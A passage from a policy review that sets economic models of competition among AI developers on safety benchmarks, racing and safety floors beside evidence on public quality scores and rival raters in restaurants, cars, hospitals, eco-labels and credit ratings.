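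The paper then lets developers invest again in every period. If returns diminish, and developers that are behind on a criterion improve there in proportion to the gap, the gaps eventually close, so developers can approach the same level despite having different strengths along the way. The catch-up assumption is demanding, because a developer far behind must still be able to make good progress. Developers in this part of the model also look only one period ahead, so none invests early to discourage a rival.

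The model has no buyers, prices or accidents, and it rules out score gaming because a higher capability is always a real improvement. Raman and colleagues compare its predictions with leaderboard data, but they say the data do not establish that evaluation causes the patterns.

### When being alike is costly

*Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (Raghavan, 2024) models competition between people who use AI tools to make things such as stories, pictures or advertisements. Producers earn less from work that resembles someone else's. Raghavan's main result is that stronger competition makes their work more varied.

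He gives an example with two producers and two kinds of content, one worth 3 and one worth 2. Producers who make the same kind share its value, so if both make the better kind, each gets 1.5. Both use the same AI tool, whose output is partly random, and each can adjust the odds of getting each kind. In equilibrium, each makes the better kind with probability 4/5. Social welfare would be highest at 3/5, because at 4/5 demand for the other kind often goes unmet. With a third producer, the equilibrium probability would fall to about 0.68.

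Competition among the people who use AI tools also affects the companies that make them. Raghavan proves that a tool that ranks every possible output correctly can keep the whole market against any rival. If a tool has flaws and enough users, a rival can always be designed to win some of those users by doing well what the first tool does badly.

The tool that scores best when tested alone may therefore not do best against rivals. Raghavan had small language models play Scattergories, a word game in which players look for answers that nobody else will give. With a single player, Meta's Llama 3.1 gave a valid answer 92% of the time and Microsoft's Phi-3.5 only 68%. With enough players, Phi-3.5 did better than Llama 3.1 because it had a wider range of valid answers.

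In Raman and colleagues' contest, shared weights tend to make developers similar, and differences in cost keep them distinct. In Raghavan's market, buyers reward difference. That assumption is reasonable for advertisements but seems wrong for most safety tests, because a hospital does not value a secure agent any less when another developer's agent is also secure.

His argument about gaps applies better to permissiveness. If every leading model refuses some kind of request, a developer can attract the users who make such requests by offering a model that complies. A safety benchmark would give that model a low score, and some of those users might choose it because of the score.

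### When safety slows a developer down

In the models so far, buyers or raters reward safety. In another group of models, the prize goes to whoever builds a powerful technology first, and work on safety takes time away from building it.

The best known of these models is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. Bova, Müller and Harack state it compactly in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability of avoiding a disaster that destroys the prize for everyone, so a level of 0.3 means a 70% chance of disaster.

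The winner's level of safety depends on its lead in capability and on enmity, *e*, the model's measure of how much the teams dislike losing to each other. At an enmity of 0, a team is just as happy for a rival to win, while at 1 it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster. When the teams know each other's capabilities, the winner's safety is its lead divided by *e*, up to a maximum of 1.

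Suppose Aspen has a capability of 0.9 and Birch has 0.6, a lead of 0.3 for Aspen. If Aspen chooses safety *s*, Birch can overtake it by choosing a safety just below *s* − 0.3. Winning is then worth about *s* − 0.3 to Birch, while losing is worth (1 − *e*) × *s*, so Birch stays behind only if *s* is no more than 0.3/*e*. Aspen chooses exactly this maximum, which is 0.3 when *e* is 1 and 0.6 when *e* is 0.5.

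A close race is more dangerous in this model because a small lead leaves little room for safety. More teams also raise the risk. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 0.6 and enmity is 1, the average risk of disaster is 80% with two teams and 90% with five.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman show that the danger can rise when teams learn more about how their capabilities compare, which is the information a capability leaderboard provides. Later work is more favourable to publishing such comparisons. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) cites a model in which revealing capabilities reduces risk, except when rivalry is fierce and a team that cuts corners is almost certain to win. Both results concern information about capability, and a safety score could have a different effect, especially if someone rewarded high scores.

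The race model has no such reward, and only the winner's safety matters. Bova and colleagues look for a remedy that works without one in a Windfall Clause, under which every developer promises to give away part of any enormous profit. This narrows the gap between winning and losing. If the teams pledged half the prize to causes whose success they regarded as 40% as bad as a disaster, enmity would in effect fall from 1 to 0.625, and Aspen's safety would rise from 0.3 to 0.48. This requires the developers to believe that the winner would keep its promise.

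In Jensen and colleagues' own model, the conflict between safety and speed varies in degree. They call it the safety tax, the extra cost of deploying a safe system when an equally capable unsafe one is available. Developers buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance, and a disaster harms everyone.

In the model, a 1% increase in the computing power used for safety raises safety by about α%, and a 1% increase in the computing power used for performance raises performance by about β%. Each 1% gain in performance reduces safety by about θ%. If a developer doubles the computing power it uses for both, its odds of avoiding a disaster change by a factor of 2 to the power α − θβ. With α and β both at 0.5, the odds improve by 19% when θ is 0.5 and worsen by 29% when θ is 2.

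If the developers are identical, more expensive computing power makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β, which means that performance has been outpacing safety. Otherwise it makes them less safe.

A large enough subsidy to one developer makes the probability of disaster arbitrarily small, because rivals can no longer keep up and the favoured developer can take more care. A smaller subsidy can increase the danger, even when it goes to a developer that is somewhat more concerned about safety than its rivals. Jensen and colleagues checked these claims by computer for many parameter values but did not prove them in general.

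They add that the safety tax may be small, or even negative, where only safe products do well in the market, as with self-driving cars. A trusted safety benchmark could bring the market for AI models closer to this by letting customers reject unsafe ones, at least for hazards that customers care about.

### Safety floors

A safety floor acts directly on the developer that has chosen lower safety. In the textbook market, the follower picks a quality of 4/7 to avoid a price war. If a regulator required at least 0.8, the follower would choose exactly 0.8. The leader's price would fall from 1/4 to 1/8 and the follower's from 1/14 to 1/20. The share of people who buy nothing would fall from 1/8 to 1/16. Both companies would earn less profit, which may help explain why sellers resist floors their customers would like.

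The leader in that market already has the highest possible quality. Uri Ronnen, in *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (1991), removes that limit and makes quality expensive to develop. When a minimum standard forces the follower to improve, the leader improves too, to regain some of its lead. Quality rises throughout the market, and quality-adjusted prices fall. A minimum standard can therefore give companies already above it a reason to improve further, contrary to the worry that they would stop.

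The reason may be weak, however. Suppose that quality *q* costs *q*²/2 to develop, and that buyers are the same as before. Without a floor, the leader chooses about 0.253 and the follower about 0.048. A floor of 0.064 raises the follower's quality by a third but the leader's by only about 1%. If the floor is above roughly 0.096, twice the follower's original quality, the follower cannot cover its costs and leaves the market. The leader then has no rival to stay ahead of and lowers its quality to 0.25.

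Ronnen assumes that companies pay for quality up front and then compete on price. Safety training fits this assumption fairly well, but a filter that checks every message does not, because its cost grows with use. The minimum quality standard must also apply to every seller, which it would not if developers could pick an easier rater.

A floor has a similar effect in the contest between Aspen and Birch. Suppose a regulator required a capability of at least 0.19 on both misuse and injection, compared with the 0.69 that each developer reaches on its strength. Aspen would have to invest 1.14 in injection, and Birch the same in misuse. Each would also raise the investment in its strength from 1 to 1.09, because its rival would be a little closer. The floor would end complete specialisation, but it would more than double each developer's total investment.

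Safety floors can also do harm if they apply to the wrong company. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, study products developed by two companies in turn. A general developer builds a model and makes it safe to some degree. A specialist then adapts the model for a use such as medical screening and may make it safer. The two share the revenue, which in the simplest version is proportional to the final level of safety. Each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

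With no regulation and an even split of the revenue, each company adds 0.25 to the product's safety, for a total of 0.5. If a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below that total, the general developer adds nothing because it knows the specialist must reach 0.49 anyway. The specialist then adds the full 0.49, and the final product is slightly less safe than it was without regulation. The general developer's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.245, and the specialist's falls from 0.1875 to about 0.005.

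Lower floors can do more damage. If the two companies split revenue evenly, any floor between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety, and the final product is only as safe as the floor requires. A floor of 0.38 would reduce safety by almost a quarter. Below 0.375, the general developer would rather carry on as before, because a product that only met the floor would lose too much revenue. Laufer and colleagues prove that, in this version of the model, some floor reduces safety however the two companies share revenue.

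Floors on both companies can work much better. If the regulator requires the general developer to reach 0.5 and the finished product to reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Both companies would have liked to do this without regulation, but neither could trust the other to do its part without the binding requirement that the floors provide.

For AI, this is an argument for testing the underlying model as well as the products that other companies build on it. But Laufer and colleagues' model contains no rivalry between general developers, so it cannot show whether such floors would start or stop a race between them. Its more favourable result also depends on buyers paying for the extra safety. If buyers would pay nothing to avoid a hazard, the same floors would only add to both companies' costs, giving both a reason to lobby against the floors.

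## Studies of public safety and quality scores in other industries

Most of the formal models assume that buyers know how good each product is and that a higher score means a better product, but both assumptions can fail in practice. Governments, insurers and consumer groups have published scores for restaurants, cars, hospitals and nursing homes, and researchers have studied how the sellers responded.

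### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county passed an ordinance, effective 16 January 1998, requiring restaurants to display the grade from their latest hygiene inspection on a card in the window. Inspectors had been visiting restaurants for many years, but customers had not seen the results. A score of 90 or more out of 100 earned an A, 80 to 89 a B and 70 to 79 a C. A restaurant that scored below 70 had to display its numerical score.

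Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, followed 13,544 of the county's restaurants from 1996 to 1998. Where restaurants had to display the card, inspection scores rose by an average of 4.4 points, or 5.3%. Some cities in the county were slow to adopt the ordinance, so restaurants there received a card but did not have to display it. Their scores still rose by 3.9%, perhaps because owners expected display to become compulsory soon.

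This part of the study mostly compares the same restaurants before and after they received cards, because every restaurant got one at its first inspection after the ordinance took effect. The county also changed its scoring rules in March 1998, two months after it introduced the cards. Jin and Leslie adjusted for this, but the two changes came so close together that it is hard to be sure how much each contributed.

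The evidence on revenue is stronger. Inspectors arrived at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first card served as a comparison group. Before the cards, a restaurant's revenue did not respond to changes in its hygiene score. With compulsory cards, revenue rose by 5.7% at A-grade restaurants and 0.7% at B-grade restaurants, and fell by 1% at C-grade restaurants. For a restaurant with average revenue of about $260,000 a year, an A added nearly $15,000.

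Scores can also rise because inspectors become more lenient. The distribution of scores was smooth before the cards but afterwards had a sharp spike at exactly 90, the minimum for an A. Jin and Leslie think some inspectors overlooked a violation when a restaurant was a point or two short. But violations involving the building, such as poor ventilation or too few washbasins, also fell by 19%. Inspectors can't easily ignore these, since a colleague might later ask why nobody had recorded them.

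The Transparency Policy Project reports that the share of Los Angeles restaurants with an A grade rose from 58% to 83% by 2003, but that inspectors also seem to have become more lenient. In *Fudging the Nudge*, Ho (2012) studied more than 700,000 inspections in ten jurisdictions and found grade inflation in San Diego and large inconsistencies between inspectors in New York. A rising share of A grades is therefore weak evidence that kitchens became cleaner.

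### The dispute over hospital admissions

A fall in illness would be better evidence. Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998 but rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. Admissions for other digestive disorders rose by 2.9% in Los Angeles, so people there were not going to hospital less in general. After further adjustments, Jin and Leslie estimated that compulsory cards had reduced food-related admissions by 20%. They concluded that customers switching to cleaner restaurants could not explain the whole decline.

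Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, identified policy debates about restaurant grading in other places and found that officials and commentators had cited this figure in 61% of them. The researchers had planned to use hospital admissions to judge a grading trial in Seattle, but admissions varied too much for them to detect even a 20% effect. They then re-examined the Los Angeles study to find out why it had detected one.

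The original study used hospital records from 1995 to 1999. Ho and colleagues extended them back to 1983 and collected reports of salmonella cases from 1964 onwards. Southern California had one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in the state's history in the years before the restaurant grade cards, apparently because of contamination at a single large egg ranch. Cases peaked in about 1994 and were already falling when the cards were introduced. In 1998, the reported salmonella rate fell by 20% in Los Angeles and by 41% in neighbouring Orange County, which did not grade restaurants.

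Ho and colleagues then ran a placebo test. They applied the original method to the other Southern California counties as if these had introduced cards in 1998, although none had changed its grading policy. They estimated an effect about as large as the one in Los Angeles.

They also found a flaw in the statistical model, which assumed that food-related admissions and other digestive admissions followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, although one was falling and the other was rising. After they corrected this and used the rest of Southern California as the comparison group, the estimated effect of compulsory cards was zero. But the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 18% fewer admissions to 22% more, so the cards may still have prevented some illness.

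In a reply published under the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) accept that the decline in Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the decline in the rest of Southern California. The Los Angeles decline was still pronounced compared with central and northern California, and they suggest that the city's cards may have improved hygiene throughout Southern California. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019), in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*, respond that the region covers more than 55,000 square miles and that any such spillover should have appeared first and most strongly in Los Angeles.

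The outbreak seems a much better explanation. San Diego is 120 miles away and had graded its restaurants since 1947, so it is hard to see why they would have improved as quickly as restaurants that had just received their first cards.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue. Customers probably responded to the cards, and some restaurants made real repairs. It is unknown whether fewer people became ill as a result.

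### Crash ratings in Europe

Euro NCAP, a crash-testing programme backed by the British and Swedish governments and by motoring and consumer organisations, published its first results on 4 February 1997. Car makers already had to pass basic legal tests, but until then nobody published the results. According to Global NCAP's *Euro NCAP Marks 20th Anniversary Of Life-Saving Crash Tests*, buyers had no way to compare the safety of one car with another.

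Euro NCAP's first round of tests rated seven small cars on a scale of up to four stars. The Ford Fiesta and Volkswagen Polo earned three and the Rover 100 only one. Sales of the Rover collapsed and the company withdrew it six months later, according to Evo's *Euro NCAP turns 20*, while rivals with two stars survived. The rating may have had less effect than this suggests, since the Rover was an update of a car from 1980 and would probably have been withdrawn soon anyway.

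According to the AA, a British motoring organisation, manufacturers claimed that the tests were too severe for any car to earn four stars. Five months later the Volvo S40 earned four, the only one of 13 family cars to do so (Euro NCAP, 1997). This disproved the claim, but it does not show that the ratings made any car safer, because Volvo could hardly have designed the S40 in five months.

The clearest signs of competition came later. In June 2001 the Renault Laguna became the first car to earn five stars, a rating Euro NCAP had by then added to its scale. Matthew Avery, who has worked with Euro NCAP since it began, says in What Car?'s *The history of Euro NCAP crash tests* that manufacturers then "started to compete over whose cars would gain five-star ratings". Renault advertised its rating. Its Modus earned five stars in November 2004, though some people had suggested that was too much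 to ask of a small car.

Avery is not a neutral source, but the order of events supports his account. However, Europe has no comparison group of carmakers whose cars were not rated, and crash laws were changing in the same years. The European Commission credits Euro NCAP with a significant influence on car design "together with key legislative provisions".

The stars seem to be related to real injuries. The Commission cites research finding that cars with three or four stars were about 30% safer in collisions with other cars than cars with two stars or no rating. But careful drivers may be more likely to buy highly rated cars, and those cars may also be newer. The US government reports that the chance of a life-threatening injury in rated cars has fallen by about a third, but that figure comes from the crash tests themselves, so it mostly restates the scores.

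### The side of the car that nobody tested

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American body funded by insurers, rates cars as good, acceptable, marginal or poor. In 2012 it introduced the small-overlap test, in which a car travelling at 40 mph hits a rigid barrier with only the outer 25% of its front. Such crashes bypass a typical vehicle's main front structure. IIHS at first tested only the driver's side, because cars on the road always have a driver but not always a passenger.

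In the first tests, about 10% of vehicles were rated good and 40% were rated poor. By 2016, 13 manufacturers had changed the structure of 97 vehicles, and nearly three-quarters of those vehicles then earned a good rating.

Some of this improvement carried over to real crashes. IIHS's *Small overlap front crash rating program delivers real-world benefits* reports that drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12% less likely to die in frontal crashes than drivers of poor-rated ones. The analysis adjusted for factors such as driver age and vehicle weight. This finding supports the test as a measure of safety, but it can't show how much safer cars would have become without the test.

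Mueller and Nolan (2016), in *Comparison of vehicle structure and occupant responses*, then ran the same crash test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had all been rated good on the driver's side. IIHS's *Small overlap gap* (2016) gives the ratings these SUVs would have received for the passenger's side.

| Vehicle | Driver's side | Passenger's side |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 Hyundai Tucson | Good | Good |
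| 2015 Buick Encore | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Honda CR-V | Good | Acceptable |
| 2015 Mazda CX-5 | Good | Acceptable |
| 2014 Nissan Rogue | Good | Marginal |
| 2014 Subaru Forester | Good | Marginal |
| 2015 Toyota RAV4 | Good | Poor |

In the passenger-side crash test, the RAV4's passenger door opened and the barrier pushed up to 13 inches further into the cabin than it had on the driver's side. When engineers removed the bumper covers, they could see that the RAV4 and the Rogue were built differently on the left and right. The Forester and the CX-5 looked symmetrical, but the barrier also pushed much further into them on the passenger's side.

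Small differences may have other causes, since results vary a little from crash to crash and the parts that hold the pedals and steering wheel can brace the driver's side. But IIHS also ran two passenger-side tests of an older kind of crash, with a 40% overlap, and the RAV4 and the CR-V both performed well enough for a good rating. Countries where people drive on the left test that crash with the driver on the other side, so a maker selling the same model worldwide needs both sides to be strong. Only IIHS ran the small-overlap test. The RAV4's weakness on the passenger side therefore appeared only in the crash that raters tested on just the driver's side.

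Each car's untested side acts as a comparison group for its tested side, with the same maker, model and buyers. This is unusually good evidence that the rating caused the change, although it comes from only seven vehicles. Drivers really were safer, so this is not score gaming in the strict sense. The makers were not necessarily being devious either, because IIHS had encouraged them to start with the driver's side if that let them improve more vehicles quickly.

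IIHS began rating passenger-side crash protection in October 2017 and required a good or acceptable rating for its top award for 2018. Ten of the first 13 mid-size cars were rated good, according to Automotive Fleet's *10 Cars Excel in IIHS Passenger-Side Crash Test* (2017). Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Crash-Tests Compact SUVs for Passenger Safety* (2018) reports that five of seven small SUVs were rated good in April 2018, while the Ford Escape was rated poor. None of those seven had been in the 2016 check, so the two groups are not a strict before-and-after comparison.

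Carmakers had probably started work before the ratings began. Becky Mueller of IIHS says in The Truth About Cars' *IIHS Throws Another Hurdle at Automakers* (2017) that "some manufacturers were paying attention" to the 2016 check. Many cars had better passenger airbags, apparently designed for both the IIHS test and one the government was considering. Almost every vehicle IIHS tests is now rated good on both sides.

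### Patients a hospital can turn away

A hospital can lower its death rate by operating only on healthier patients, but a car maker cannot improve its crash rating by selling only to careful drivers.

Suppose a hospital performs heart surgery on 80 patients who each have a 1% risk of dying and 20 who each have a 10% risk. It can expect 2.8 deaths per 100 operations. If it turns the sicker patients away, its expected death rate falls to 1%, although its surgeons are no better.

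Raters try to prevent this by comparing actual deaths with the number expected given how ill the patients were. But surgeons may know things the records leave out. Suppose half of the 20 sicker patients really have a 5% risk and the other half 15%. A hospital that turns away only the 15% group can expect 1.3 deaths where the rater expects 1.8, so it appears 28% better than average.

David Dranove and colleagues studied the effects of publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery in New York and Pennsylvania in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They compared elderly heart patients in those states with patients elsewhere, before and after publication. After publication, hospitals and surgeons selected healthier patients for surgery. Patients also became better matched to hospitals, but on balance health outcomes worsened, particularly for sicker patients. Ho and colleagues summarise the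 conclusion as a loss of social welfare caused by patient selection.

The main objection is that only two states published report cards, and something else may have changed there at the same time. Dranove and colleagues also limit their conclusion to the short run. Over time, hospitals might improve their surgery or raters might adjust scores better for how ill patients are.

Nursing home scores can mislead in another way. In 2002 the American government began publishing measures of the care in each home. *Multitasking, Information Disclosure, and Product Quality* (Susan Feng Lu, 2012) compared these measures with others that the government did not publish. After publication, homes improved on the published measures and got worse on the unpublished ones.

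This is worse than what happened with small-overlap crashes, where there is no sign that carmakers weakened the passenger's side. A nurse who spends more time on one kind of care has less for another, whereas strengthening the driver's side of a car takes only money away from the passenger's side. Nursing homes supplied much of Lu's data themselves, so some of the improvement may have been in their reporting rather than their care.

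### Four conditions for a score to raise real quality

The cases differ in whether buyers saw the score, whether producers could choose whom they served, whether the rater updated the test, and whether buyers themselves bore the harm.

| Case | Buyers saw the score | Producers chose whom they served | Rater updated the test | Buyer bore the harm | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | Yes, in the window | Hardly | Slightly | Mostly | Higher scores, some real repairs, health effect disputed |
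| Cars, people inside | Yes, often in advertisements | No | Yes | Largely | Real gains where raters tested |
| Cars, pedestrians | Yes, but few seem to have acted on it | No | Later | No | Very little for years |
| Heart surgery | Yes, though doctors often guide the choice | Yes | New death rates each year | Yes | Selection, and worse outcomes for sicker patients |
| Nursing homes | Yes, with little effect on choice | To some extent | Later | Yes | Gains on published measures, losses on others |

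Five cases cannot establish the separate effect of four conditions. Some comparisons within a case are more informative.

Showing buyers a score that is already public can affect their choices. San Francisco already published restaurant hygiene scores when researchers worked with the review website Yelp to post them on restaurants' pages. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to the others. A prominent warning about the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions there by a further 9%, and restaurants with a warning were less likely to get a second one.

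Evidence from nursing homes complicates this condition. Ho and colleagues cite a 2012 study by Werner and others in which report cards led patients to choose better homes only to a "minimal" extent. Yet the homes in Lu's study changed their practices. Managers may have worried about regulators or their own reputations, much as law schools worried about their rank.

Developers' freedom to choose their customers matters less when an AI benchmark tests every model on the same questions. It would matter a great deal if raters scored developers on real incidents. Birch could then lower its incident rate by refusing to serve hospitals or banks, where mistakes do the most damage, without making its model any safer.

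The IIHS side-impact test shows why raters need to update their tests. Only about one in five models earned a good rating when the test began in 2003. IIHS's *Small SUVs struggle in new, tougher side test* reports that by 2021 all 20 small SUVs it covered had good ratings in the original test, which could therefore no longer distinguish between them. Only one of the 20 earned a good rating in the tougher test. Automotive Fleet reports that 10 of 18 mid-size SUVs later did so, though the test may be easier for larger vehicles.

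Harder tests are useful only if they resemble the situations that still cause harm. IIHS chooses its tests by studying which crashes kill and injure the most people. AI raters have far fewer accidents to study, and they hope never to have any involving a hazard such as a pathogen.

The strongest evidence on whether it matters who bears the harm comes from Euro NCAP, which gave the same cars separate stars for protecting occupants and pedestrians. The pedestrian stars measured protection for people other than the car's buyer. At least ten years after the first tests, the European Commission called the industry's response on pedestrian protection "very poor". Only one car had earned four stars for it, and less than 7% had earned three. The Commission expected improvement only when new legislation came into force.

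Protecting pedestrians may also have been harder or more expensive than protecting occupants, so incentives may not explain the whole gap. But the comparison supports the earlier worry that customers will not pay developers to prevent harm to strangers.

In 2009 Euro NCAP began including pedestrian protection in its overall star rating, so carmakers that wanted to advertise five stars could no longer ignore it. An AI rater could similarly combine risks to third parties and risks that customers care about, such as hijacked agents, in one rating and require a minimum score on each.

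### Whether producers moved into niches

Jin and Leslie found that the spread of restaurants' hygiene scores narrowed sharply after the scores were published, and by the end of 1998 about 70% of restaurants scored above 90. This is the opposite of specialisation, in which some restaurants would have kept dirty kitchens and charged less. They had considered that possibility because revealing differences between restaurants could soften price competition. Restaurant prices in the Los Angeles area also fell relative to those elsewhere, although Jin and Leslie call this evidence only suggestive. The fall need not turn into the price war of Shaked and Sutton's model, because restaurants also differ in food and location.

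Car makers also converged on good ratings, and Renault's lead in five-star cars did not last. Protection that raters had not yet tested remained uneven. When IIHS extended its 40%-overlap test to cover the back seat in 2022, many makers turned out to have improved only the front. No minivan won an award in the round that FenderBender's *Higher Standards Mean Fewer Crash Test Winners* describes. Makers seem to have followed the test rather than specialised by customer, because they sell minivans to families, and specialising should have given minivans some of the safest back seats on the market.

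Hospitals came closer to niche specialisation, since patients became better matched to the hospitals that treated them. This can help the sickest patients if they end up with the surgeons best able to treat them, but it harms them if hospitals turn them away and nobody else is willing to operate.

Companies may also be more likely to specialise when buyers want different things. In an article by Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie gives the example of health insurance plans. One customer wants the cheapest plan and another wants the best care at any price, so a single grade would mean different things to each. He adds that the plans might start trying to raise their grades "even if the particular criteria used were not the ideal ones". A single safety grade for AI models would have the same problem wherever customers disagree about how strict a model should be.

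## Studies of rival standards and competing raters

If one grade cannot suit every customer, several raters could each publish their own, and customers could follow whichever rater shares their priorities. But having rival raters can also let producers influence who rates them. Los Angeles restaurants could not choose who inspected their kitchens, but bond issuers, car owners and timber companies have had some say in who judges them, and researchers have studied how this affects the judgements.

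### The most lenient certifier that buyers believe

Forum shopping is a legal term for seeking the court most likely to rule in one's favour. Lerner and Tirole (2006), in *A Model of Forum Shopping*, apply the idea to authors, bond issuers and others who need a certifier to vouch for what they offer. In their model, a product's owner, who is unsure how good it is, chooses a certifier. The certifier studies the product and makes a recommendation, and users then decide whether to adopt the product. Certifiers differ in how much they sympathise with the owner rather than the users.

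A lenient certifier is more likely to approve a product, but users know which certifiers are lenient and trust their approval less. The product's owner therefore does best by choosing the most lenient certifier that users still believe.

In a simplified example, a product's quality is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and buyers will only buy a product if its expected quality is at least 70. A certifier with a pass mark of 40 approves 60% of products, which average 70. A pass mark of 60 would also satisfy buyers, but only 40% of products would pass. With a pass mark of 20, 80% would pass, but they would average 60 and nobody would buy them. The seller therefore picks the certifier with the pass mark of 40.

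A seller with a good reputation can use a less strict certifier. If buyers treat the seller's reputation as worth 10 points, the certificate only has to show that quality averages 60, and a pass mark of 20 is enough. The strictest certifiers may therefore attract sellers whom buyers have little other reason to trust.

All this depends on buyers knowing the pass marks. If they treated all certificates alike, every seller would go to whichever certifier approved everything.

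Sellers can also try a strict certifier first and a lenient one later. In *Fear of Rejection?*, Farhi, Lerner and Tirole (2013) explain why certifiers may not disclose which applicants they reject. Sellers want to avoid the stigma of rejection, and secrecy also makes a lower-tier certificate look worse, which gives the strict certifier more market power.

In the example, suppose a certifier with a pass mark of 70 opens and every seller tries it first. Products with just the lenient certificate now have a quality between 40 and 70. They average only 55, so buyers no longer want them. Because rejections are secret, buyers will also suspect that a seller who never applied to the strict certifier was rejected by it. Competition between raters can thus discourage leniency, as long as buyers understand the difference between the certificates.

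### An industry label against a campaign group's label

Industries sometimes set up their own certifier. For example, a coalition of American industry groups objected to the limits that LEED, a green building standard, placed on certain plastics and forest products, and promoted the weaker Green Globes standard instead. Fischer and Lyon model this kind of rivalry in *Competing Environmental Labels*.

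In their model, companies can make their production greener, and buyers will pay extra for greener goods but can't identify them without a label. A campaign group sets its label's standard to maximise total environmental improvement, while a trade association sets its standard to maximise the industry's total profit. Each company adopts whichever label is more profitable for it, or neither.

In the simplest version, a product that meets standard *s* sells for an extra ln(1 + *s*), and meeting the standard costs a company θ × *s*, where θ is spread evenly between 0.1 and 1.1 across companies. With only one label, a company adopts it when the extra revenue exceeds the cost. Multiplying each standard by the share of companies that meet it gives the average improvement across the industry.

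| Labels available | Standard | Share of companies | Average improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaign group's only | 9 | 15.6% | 1.40 |
| Industry's only | 2.16 | 43.2% | 0.94 |
| Both: campaign group's | 9 | 8.4% | 1.40 from both together |
| Both: industry's | 1.53 | 42.3% | |

When the industry adds its own label alongside the campaign group's, nearly half of the campaign group's companies switch to the easier label, while many companies that had done nothing now improve a little. If the costs of improving are spread evenly across companies, the two effects cancel exactly. The industry also sets a lower standard than it would if its label were the only one, because the companies that can improve most cheaply choose the stricter label and the industry sets its standard to suit the rest.

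Fischer and Lyon also simulated other spreads of costs and other patterns of what buyers will pay. The industry loosened its standard in every simulation, and its profits rose. The environment sometimes did better with two labels and sometimes worse. In one simulation where it did worse, buyers paid a high premium for even a modest improvement. In that case, 80% of companies adopted the campaign group's label when it was the only one, but only 20% did once the industry label appeared, even though the campaign group had loosened its standard to compete.

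A second label tends to help when only a few companies can improve cheaply, because it gives the others an achievable target, but it tends to do harm when most companies could have met the stricter standard. In the model, the labels are accurate and buyers understand them perfectly. Real buyers often don't, which gives a weak label a further advantage.

Labels can differ in breadth as well as strictness. *Inefficient NGO labels* models competing campaign groups that choose whether to cover a wide range of behaviour or a narrow niche. Raters, as well as producers, may therefore specialise.

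### Credit ratings after Fitch expanded

Companies that issue bonds pay agencies to rate how likely the companies are to repay, and investors read the ratings for free. Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated the business, but then a third agency, Fitch, expanded. In the median industry, Fitch's share of bond ratings rose from less than a tenth in 1997 to about a third by 2007.

Fitch's market share grew more in some industries than in others. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, used this variation to study how the two older agencies responded between 1995 and 2006. Their main comparisons control for lasting differences between industries and for trends that affected all industries.

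Ratings from the older agencies rose where Fitch's market share grew. A 14-percentage-point increase in that share (one standard deviation) was associated with a one-step upgrade, such as from A− to A, for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and adjusted for its finances, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only weakly statistically significant.

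The ratings also became less informative. They explained less of the variation in bond yields and predicted default less well. Where Fitch's share was low, companies that S&P rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as those it rated "investment grade", the safer category. Where Fitch's share was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely. An investor who knew that grades had drifted upwards could adjust for it, but could do much less about grades that separated risky companies from safe ones less well.

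Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where defaults were hard to foresee. They found that accounting figures predicted default no worse in the industries where Fitch grew. Forum shopping is also an unlikely explanation, because Moody's and S&P rate essentially all taxable corporate bonds sold publicly in the United States, whether or not the issuer pays. A company could add a rating from Fitch, but it couldn't avoid being rated by the other two.

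Becker and Milbourn think the reason is reputation. An agency works to make its ratings accurate because a good reputation brings future business. If a new rival reduces the profit the agency can expect from that business, the agency has less reason to protect its reputation. Competition could therefore weaken ratings even if no producer could choose its rater.

Other economists dispute the basic finding. In *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) used a different method to control for unobserved differences between industries and found no relation between Fitch's market share and the level of ratings. This objection is serious because Fitch did not enter industries at random. Some of the same differences might also explain the result on defaults. The credit-rating evidence therefore seems suggestive but not conclusive.

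Results from related markets are also mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* covers ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller agency, gained share. DBRS seems to have been fairly lenient, however. Regulatory pressure weakened any tendency to inflate ratings.

Becker and Milbourn themselves point to two cases where competition helped. When S&P began rating insurers, which until then had a single rater, the ratings became more informative. Competition also helped among the analysts who forecast companies' results for investors. Investors pay those analysts indirectly and soon find out whether a short-term forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after its first rating.

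### Emissions testers who want the customer back

New York State requires cars to pass an emissions test and licenses private garages to carry it out. Drivers want to pass, so a garage that fails them may lose their next test and years of repair work, which can be worth thousands of dollars a year. Garages can't compete by charging less for the test, because the state fixes the price.

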